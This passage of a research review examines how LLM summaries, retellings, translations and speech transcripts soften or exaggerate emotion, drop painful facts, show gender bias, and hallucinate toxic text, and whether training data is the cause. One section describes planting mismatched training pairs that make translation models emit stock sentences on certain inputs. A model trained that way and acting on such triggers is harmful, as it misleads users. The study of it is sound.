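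The same instruction had almost no effect on facts. In a separate experiment with a news article about library renovations, the researchers tracked 26 facts and phrases. An average of 8.7 survived the chain, compared with 8.8 in the version for a human reader. The city's name always survived, but quotations and cautious phrases such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few steps.

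Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, including one that warned of violent confrontations. When four arguments appeared in the same text, 29% of the warning's key points survived, compared with 27% for an argument for free speech and 15% for one about the university's reputation. When each argument had its own chain, 28% of the warning's key points survived, compared with 38% for the reputation argument. The warning therefore had no general advantage over the other arguments.

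### Why the results differ

Each of the three studies used different models and instructions, and they measured different things:

| | ChatGPT (2023) | Six models (2024) | Gemini 3.0 Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make the story shorter | Rephrase, take inspiration or continue | Share the important parts |
| Steps | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Main measure | Which details survive | Toxicity and positivity | Facts, arguments, intensity and type of emotion |
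| Result | Threats and bad events survive best | Toxic wording disappears | Emotion weakens, but anger and anxiety last |

The studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. A model can consistently keep threats while describing them in calmer language. For example, if a witness writes, "He screamed that he'd slit the guard's throat, the sick bastard," a model might summarize this as "The man threatened to kill the guard." This summary would count as retaining a threat in the ChatGPT study, but as less toxic and less intense in the other two, because it drops the profanity and much of the emotion.

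Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Perez and colleagues tested six models, including a later version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the ChatGPT of January 2023. Toxic wording disappeared from that version's chains too. So a model doesn't have to belong to a newer generation to remove toxic language, even if its close relative kept threats and bad events.

Newer models may still select different facts. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought later models would plausibly show the same preferences, because developers would have little reason to train most of them away. A preference for mentioning that a shoe can sprain an ankle, for example, is unlikely to offend anyone. The simplest test would be to give Acerbi and Stubbersfield's stories to current models and score the summaries for which details they keep and how strong their wording is.

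The presence of post-training can't by itself explain the difference between the newer models and the older one, because OpenAI had already used human feedback to train the original ChatGPT. Post-training has probably changed since then in ways that matter, but the comparison of base and post-trained models includes only two measures of tone, toxicity and positivity, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes models more likely to drop a threat or describe it more calmly.

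The instruction affects how much the text changes. Besides the effect of mentioning a human reader, Perez and colleagues found that the pull was weakest when models had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they were free to continue the text. In repeated translation, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and less random word choice reduced distortion but didn't eliminate it.

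In some tasks, LLMs add emotion rather than mute it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), LLM revisions of essays about self-driving cars used more emotional language than the original drafts, while human revisions barely changed the amount.

Retellings often change most in the early steps. Emotional intensity in Gemini's chains fell mostly within the first ten steps. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied how paraphrasing changes the certainty of claims, and found that most of the change in scientific texts came at the first step. In medical texts, however, overconfidence became more common as the chain went on. If a warning that a drug "may damage the liver" becomes a statement that it "damages the liver", the threat has grown even though the tone is calm.

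### Single summaries of the news

Most people read summaries made directly from the original text, and the best evidence on how those summaries change it comes from news. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. In February and March 2026, they had the AI features in three web browsers (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet) summarize each article. Automated classifiers then rated the articles and summaries for anger, fear and negativity.

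| | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anger | 40.5% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Strong anger | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| No fear | 22.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Strong fear | 13.7% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| Negative overall | 49.1% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 38.3% |

All three browsers made the news calmer, but they reduced anger much more than fear. On average, they toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger and 21.2% of those that expressed fear. This is probably because anger in political news often comes from the writer's wording, which a summary can leave out, while fear can come from the events themselves, such as a missile attack, which a summary can hardly omit.

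The browsers also added fear when summarizing 11.7% of the articles that had none. Comet reduced fear when summarizing 17% of the articles that had it and added fear for 14% of those that didn't. But articles with fear outnumbered articles without it by more than three to one, so Comet still reduced fear about four times as often as it added it.

Some of these changes must be classification errors. The fear ratings agreed with human ratings only 74% of the time, and the anger ratings 80%. The totals in the table are more reliable than the counts of individual changes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The larger problem is that the study has no human-written summaries for comparison, and a journalist who condensed an angry column into a paragraph would probably make it calmer too.

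Invented claims were much rarer than changes in tone. Xia and colleagues checked 880 summary sentences by hand and found only nine containing claims with no basis in the article. Inventions like Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione may therefore be uncommon in these browsers, although the researchers don't report how many of the nine were violent or otherwise harmful.

Older and smaller models also changed the tone of what they summarized, but with less consistent results. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and classified each text as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5's summaries were more positive than the original for 14.2% of the interviews and more negative for 10.6%. For Llama 3 8B, the shares were nearly equal,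 at 11.6% and 10.3%.

In summaries of product reviews, GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models mostly moved strong opinions, both favorable and unfavorable, toward the middle. But they also turned 7% to 9% of all the news interviews from neutral to negative, so a reader couldn't assume that any one summary was milder than its source.

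*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) studied a related question by comparing how often 27 systems and human-written summaries framed a news story in a particular way. Smaller models such as BART often framed stories less than people did, but the researchers suspect that many of these models' summaries were too poor to convey any framing. The same problem could affect studies of emotion, since a garbled summary may seem calm only because it conveys little.

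### When a calm summary leaves out what matters

Softening the tone is a more serious problem when the source describes something terrible that happened to the speaker than when it is a political column, where a calmer version may be harmless or even welcome. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small LLMs summarize interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Psychology researchers who knew the interviews well read eight of them and judged the summaries.

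The summaries often omitted or glossed over the most painful events. They consistently left out the death of one speaker's brother. One summary mentioned the murder of a speaker's father only matter-of-factly, and a woman's long account of being molested as a child didn't appear at all. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused that last omission, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked it.

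The models' instructions are another possible cause. The models had to focus on how the speaker finds meaning in life and list the speaker's core values, which encourages an uplifting summary. The most common themes were "resilience", "family" and "personal growth". A plain request to summarize the interview might have produced fewer of these themes and left more room for painful events.

The same models could also add hostility. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and an LLM summary attributed this to a "hatred for white people". The summary replaced what the interviewee said with a generalization about a group, as did the summaries of biographies that invented nationalities.

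A milder summary of a care record can put the person it describes at a disadvantage. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used a London local authority's notes on 617 older people. He had four models summarize a male and a female version of each note. The versions were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

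Llama 3 8B's summaries showed no difference between men and women on any measure. A 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's described a "complex medical history", while the woman's described a 78-year-old "living alone in a town house".

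Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. This can be harmful in a care record, because social workers decide who gets help partly by how serious their needs appear. Someone who checked only for negative language might have missed this and concluded that the model favored women. Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed decisions about care.

The differences came mainly from omissions. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in summaries of notes that hadn't mentioned them. In about 1.6 million checks across the four models, he found 18 invented terms, 11 for women and seven for men. These models would have scored excellently on a test for hallucinations, but that test would have missed that Gemma understated women's needs.

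People write about patients in partly similar ways. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analyzed 1.8 million notes from an American hospital and found that physicians focused more on women's emotions and on men's bodily diagnoses. Gemma's similarity to human notes is a poor defense of a tool that may summarize thousands of records. Llama 3 summarized the same notes as Gemma without the difference, which shows that a model can avoid it.

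Medical summaries can also overstate a problem. For *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, experts examined a sample of reports that Llama 3.3 70B had written from interviews about psychotic symptoms. In 2.7% of the reports, the model had invented something that affected the patient's score, usually that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life. The model's scoring guidance mentioned both distress and disruption. None of the reports left out a safety concern that the patient had raised.

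## Whether training data explains the harmful errors

In the psychosis reports, the scoring guidance probably prompted the model to invent distress. Most harmful errors have no such obvious cause in the instructions, and people often blame the training data instead. Their argument has three steps:

1. Charged content is over-represented in the training data, or models learn it more strongly than its frequency warrants.
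2. When the source is unclear, a model falls back on what it has learned.
3. So its errors contain a disproportionate amount of charged content.

The experiments with ciphers and scrambled pages are good evidence that models fall back on what they have learned, but the evidence that they have learned too much charged content is much weaker.

The argument also has a gap, because it relies on how common charged wording is overall, while the errors depend on how often that wording is the most likely continuation when the model's output stops following the source.

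*No Language Left Behind* gives the example of a model that translated a Quechua sentence about treating symptoms as "It's a pain in the ass." The source sentence contributed only 20% to the last word, and the rest came from the words the model had already written, mainly "pain in the". The phrase is rare in English, but there are few other ways to finish it after those three words.

### How much harmful text there is

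Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's training data, hoping this would help the model handle a wider range of later uses. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a classifier gave only about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher.

That figure doesn't rule out harmful text in the pages counted as clean. *Dolma* (2024) explains that the classifier scored each line of a document and Meta averaged the scores. A page with 95 harmless lines scoring 0 and five vicious ones scoring 1 would average 0.05 and count as clean.

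Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, got much higher figures by having GPT-4o classify whole web pages, a million from each of three collections:

| Collection | Main defense against toxic text | Toxic pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | None | 4.1% |
| FineWeb | Excludes listed web addresses | 3.9% |
| C4 | Excludes pages with listed words | 2.1% |

The word list seems to have removed more than the address list did. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that blocking addresses may work well against pornography but doesn't directly target other offensive text. The collections differ in other ways too, so the table isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

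"Toxic" is also a broad label. It covers health disinformation and guides to fraud as well as hatred, violence and sexual content. But it leaves out news reports of violence, which Mendu and colleagues class as "topical" because they discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. Between 3.4% and 10.6% of pages were topical. A model can learn to write about murder from a news report as easily as from a threat, so the toxic share probably understates how much violent vocabulary the training data contains.

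*No Language Left Behind* found more potentially toxic words in OpenSubtitles and QED, two subtitle collections used to train some translation programs, than in sentence pairs that Meta's software had matched automatically on the web. The count included only pairs with toxic words on one side, so it measures mismatches, not the total amount of swearing in the subtitles. There seems to be no comparable published figure for the transcripts used to train speech systems.

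### Over-represented compared with what?

None of these percentages shows that charged content is over-represented, because that depends on the comparison.

To predict a transcription program's errors, its training data should be compared with what people say. Text on the web surely contains more violence than daily life, since most people see far less violence in a week than they read about, but the program writes down people's speech, not what happens to them. Web text is also cruder than textbooks and other polite writing. That difference might matter to someone choosing training data, but it doesn't help predict transcription errors, because few people speak like textbooks.

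If training frequencies drive a model's errors, the direction of those errors should depend on how the training data differs from the material being processed. Ordinary web text has a far higher proportion of sexual content than a cartoon and a far lower proportion of violence than a murder trial, so a model trained on it should make cartoon transcripts harsher and trial transcripts milder. Running one speech system on both kinds of recording would test this.

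A more direct test would compare languages to see whether NLLB adds more toxicity in those where its training data contained more toxic text. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* lists that comparison as future work.

### What models learn too well

Even if charged content isn't especially common, a model might learn it more strongly than other text. Research on memorization gives some idea of what models over-learn.

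Repetition in the training data is the best-documented reason that models reproduce text from it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when it appears more often, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. The effect of repetition can be disproportionate. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

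This is the kind of over-learning the argument depends on, but it applies to any repetitive text. A model would over-learn both an obscene advertisement and a cookie notice if they were copied across thousands of websites. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) adds that further repetition makes little difference to text a model has already memorized and much more to text it hasn't.

People tend to remember upsetting events better than dull ones, so it is tempting to assume that models do too. Nothing in the standard training method singles out emotional text. During training, the penalty for each token is:

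penalty = −log P(token | everything before it)

With natural logarithms, the training loss is 0.69 for a word the model gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for a word it gave a 1% chance. The formula is the same for harmful and harmless words. Unexpected words produce a higher loss, so "murder" in the middle of a recipe would have a large effect on the model, but so would an unexpected harmless word such as "otter".

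Studies of memorization are mostly consistent with this, since the text that models memorize most is unusual rather than upsetting. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much better a model predicts a text when that text was in its training data, so a text doesn't score high just because it is repeated often. Tables, bullet lists, pages in several languages and text in capital letters scored highest. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that models memorized texts better when the texts contained more rare words.

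The closest evidence on emotion comes from *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which examined a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. Among the negative training sentences, the 10% that the program memorized most contained 35.8% positive phrases on average, compared with 14.9% for the 10% it memorized least. So the program memorized plainly negative sentences least, apparently because they were typical and it could label them without remembering them. But the program doesn't generate text, and negative opinions aren't the same as threats or obscenities.

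No published experiment seems to have varied the emotional intensity of training text while holding repetition constant. The idea that models learn emotionally charged content especially strongly is therefore untested.

### Captions and translations that don't match

Training data can cause harmful errors without containing an unusual amount of harmful text. Translation models learn from sentences paired with their translations, and speech models from recordings paired with transcripts. Developers collect most of these pairs automatically, so some don't match. A program might pair a sentence with the translation of the next one, or a caption might appear ten seconds late.

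Training makes a model more likely to produce the text paired with each source, even when the two are unrelated. If they are unrelated, the source doesn't help predict the text, so the model can either memorize the pair or raise the text's probability for many sources at once. When the same text is paired with many unrelated sources, raising its probability for all of them reduces the training loss more, and the model learns to produce that text whatever the source.

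In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) tested this by adding 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 German-English pairs. The mismatched pairs made up about 12% of the total and were added in four different arrangements. The researchers had each model translate 21 German sentences and checked the results by hand. The last column gives BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, on a separate set of ordinary sentences.

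| Faulty pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.7 |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations | 33.8 |
| 21 wrong translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied from the training data | 33.3 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 loops | 34.0 |
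| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 planted translations reproduced | 33.9 |

The model trained on the same wrong translations paired with many source sentences turned a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation into one about a football player's victory. That German sentence wasn't in its training data, so the model had learned to produce a stock sentence for a certain kind of input rather than memorizing a wrong pair. The source sentences in the planted wrong pairs came from a different collection than the correct pairs, and the test sentences resembled the planted ones. Ordinary translations stayed about as good as before, so a developer tracking BLEU scores would probably miss the problem.

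The test was small, at 21 sentences, and the effect was weaker from English to German, where the repeated translations caused only two hallucinations. But the researchers introduced the repeated translations themselves, so the result is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

They didn't choose the planted text for its content, but one of their models still translated a sentence about rigorous inspections as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark about the privilege of fighting. A model can evidently produce such a sentence without a preference for violence. If it copies stock sentences from faulty training pairs, the share of its hallucinations that are violent will depend on how many of those sentences are violent.

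The same method could test whether models learn charged text more strongly. Researchers could plant 50 violent sentences and 50 harmless ones, matched for length and word frequency, as wrong translations, and pair each with the same number of random source sentences. If the models then produced the violent sentences more often, that would indicate that emotional intensity affects how strongly they learn text. The test would take little compute, since the models in the original experiment had only 42 million parameters.

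Raunak and colleagues also found a link between memorization and hallucination. They added a common word to the start of the 100 training sentences that a model had memorized most and of 100 random ones. This caused hallucinations for 51 of the memorized sentences and one of the random ones. With a stricter measure of memorization, the difference was smaller, with hallucinations for eight memorized sentences and four random ones. The examples of highly memorized text are mostly odd rather than shocking, such as a sum written out in words and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

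### Toxic sentences traced to their source

The recurring toxic hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found in low-resource languages are the clearest case of harmful text coming from the training data. The researchers searched the web data Meta had used to build the models' training set and found translations that matched the hallucinations exactly.

This resembles the stock sentences in the planted-pairs experiment. A few sentences repeated across many faulty pairs could be enough, so this doesn't show that obscenity was common in the Tamil training data. Low-resource languages may be especially vulnerable because a handful of bad pages makes up a larger share of a small collection. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorize more from those with less training text.

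Models can pass hallucinations on to other models. SMaLL100, a smaller translation model trained partly on the output of the largest M2M-100 model, produced copies of that model's toxic hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues measured a similar effect by having models retranslate their own training sentences. An automatic check found 41 likely hallucinations in the original translations and 120 in the output of a model trained without planted errors. The number rose to 688 for a model whose training data had been planted with repeated wrong translations.

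### What Whisper learned from

Whisper's developers, Radford and colleagues, trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They inspected some of the worst sources, found many transcripts that were incomplete or badly aligned with the audio, and removed those sources. They kept some stretches without speech so that Whisper could learn to recognize them.

Online videos often have captions that don't match the sound. A caption may read "Thanks for watching" while music plays, or credit the subtitler over a silent end screen. If such a video is cut into 30-second pieces, the last piece may have no speech but still have the transcript "Thanks for watching".

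Barański and colleagues attribute many of Whisper's stock phrases to its training on video transcripts. One of the 30 most common was "transcript emily beynon", which looks like a transcriber's credit.

The researchers also used a separate language model to estimate how likely each phrase was in English. It scored "oh my god" as far more likely than "thanks for watching", but Whisper wrote "thanks for watching" about 15 times as often. The language model was trained on Wikipedia, which isn't much like speech, but the contrast still suggests that Whisper learned to associate "thanks for watching" with an absence of speech.

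Later training may have reinforced this error. According to OpenAI, most of the audio used to train large-v3 had transcripts generated by large-v2. Any sign-offs that large-v2 inserted during silence, and that OpenAI didn't filter out, would have become training examples for large-v3.

Training data very probably explains the sign-offs, but those are harmless. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the data for the "terror knife" or the other violent passages that Whisper added to interviews. Those passages may be copies of real captions, or Whisper may have generated them one plausible word at a time. Generation seems more likely when a passage continues the speaker's story, and no single faulty caption would then be responsible.

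### Removing the faulty pairs

The best test of whether training data causes harmful errors is to change the data and retrain the model. Meta tried this while developing NLLB. *No Language Left Behind* describes a filter that removes sentence pairs with several more toxic words on one side than on the other. In a sample of such pairs from the subtitle collections, many were misaligned. Usually the toxic part was missing from the other side, and sometimes the translation had toned it down.

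In translations from English into five languages, the number of added toxic items fell by only about 5% overall. It fell from 33 to 22 in Samoan, from 9 to 6 in Southern Sotho and from 138 to 136 in Twi, but rose from 14 to 22 in Venetian. Translation quality improved in four of the languages and stayed the same in the other. The test applied several other filters at the same time, which together removed about half of the training pairs for most of the languages, so it can't isolate the toxicity filter's effect on either toxicity or quality.

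*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* reports a much better test in an appendix. The researchers trained small translation models from English into eight languages, changing only which pairs they removed for toxicity. The table shows how many toxic translations the word lists detected:

| Output language | Nothing removed | Differences of two or more toxic words removed | All differences removed | All pairs with toxic words removed |
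|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

Removing every pair with a difference reduced added toxicity by 91% across the seven languages other than French. The French model trained on unfiltered data translated far worse than the other French models, so something else probably went wrong with it. Compared with the mildly filtered French model, which translated well, the stricter filter still reduced added toxicity by 84%. In the other languages, the quality score changed by at most half a point out of 100.

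The milder filter, which is close to the one in *No Language Left Behind*, reduced the total for the seven languages by only 20%, and three of them got worse. Most of the harmful errors therefore seem to come from training pairs with a single extra toxic word, which may help explain why Meta's earlier results were modest.

This is the strongest evidence that training data causes harmful errors in a task that requires faithfulness to a source. It also suggests that mismatched pairs matter more than the amount of toxic text. The stricter filter kept profanity when both sides of a pair had the same number of toxic words, so the models could still learn to translate insults as insults, but most of the added toxicity disappeared anyway.

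Removing mismatched pairs also removes toxic text, though, so the two explanations aren't fully separate. A useful control would remove the same number of toxic words from correctly matched pairs. If added toxicity fell just as much, the amount of toxic text would be the better explanation.

The researchers used word lists to filter the data and to count the errors. Toxic words that weren't on the lists would have escaped both steps, so the true reduction is probably smaller than 91%. In French, more than a thousand translations contained listed words even after the researchers removed every training pair with a detected toxic word. The model may have assembled these words from smaller pieces, or the filter may have missed some examples.

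The test also did not measure whether the filtered models could still translate profanity. A model that has never seen a swearword will rarely add one, but it will also have trouble translating one in the source. *No Language Left Behind* warns against removing all toxic text for this reason. Mismatched pairs could also cause softening. If the English side is clean and the Spanish side contains an insult, the pair trains an English-to-Spanish model to add insults and a Spanish-to-English model to remove them.

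Later translation systems don't settle whether training data explains the harmful errors. Meta removed training pairs with unbalanced toxicity when it built SeamlessM4T, which added less toxicity than a combination of Whisper and NLLB. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) says only that the filtering "may have contributed", since the systems differed in many other ways. For its successor, described in *Seamless* (2023), Meta both filtered the training data and checked finished translations, so the effect of the data is even harder to isolate.

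Studies of open-ended writing suggest that the amount of toxic text in the training data also matters. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that removing toxic documents made a language model's own writing less toxic, with stricter filters having a larger effect. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), such a filter also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text, while filtering for quality rather than toxicity made its writing more toxic. The models in these studies had no source text to follow, whereas a source can keep a translation clean even when the model would write something offensive on its own.

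The nearest equivalent for speech is Zolkepli's retraining of Whisper, which shows that training on noises paired with empty transcripts can correct the model's tendency to produce text during silence. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing charged text from the training data of a speech model or summarizer and retraining it reduces harmful errors.

### Causes outside the training data

Some harmful errors don't require unusual training data. "Crab" and "crap" sound alike, and a speech system transcribing a children's video has many more chances to mishear "crab" as "crap" than the reverse. Similar spelling can also cause harmful errors in translation. In *No Language Left Behind*, a model translated the Kurdish word "penceya", meaning "claw", as "penis". The source text contributed 68% to the model's output of that word, so the model probably misread the source rather than ignored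 it.

The way a model chooses words also affects its errors. Whisper produced more stock phrases with a wider search, even though its learned probabilities were the same. A method called MinTox checks each translation for toxic words that aren't in the source, then searches again with those words blocked. It removed up to 95% of added toxicity in speech translation without retraining, according to *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023). But blocking a word doesn't explain why the model chose it, and the replacement may also be wrong.

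A model's design can affect how often it hallucinates. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often accompany weaknesses in the encoder and in the connections between it and the decoder. In low-resource languages, SMaLL100 hallucinated in 2.4% of translations on average, about a fifth of the rate for the largest M2M-100 model, although its training pairs came from the same collection. Guerreiro and colleagues think SMaLL100 relies more on the source because its decoder is much smaller than those of the M2M-100 models. Its training data was also more balanced across languages.
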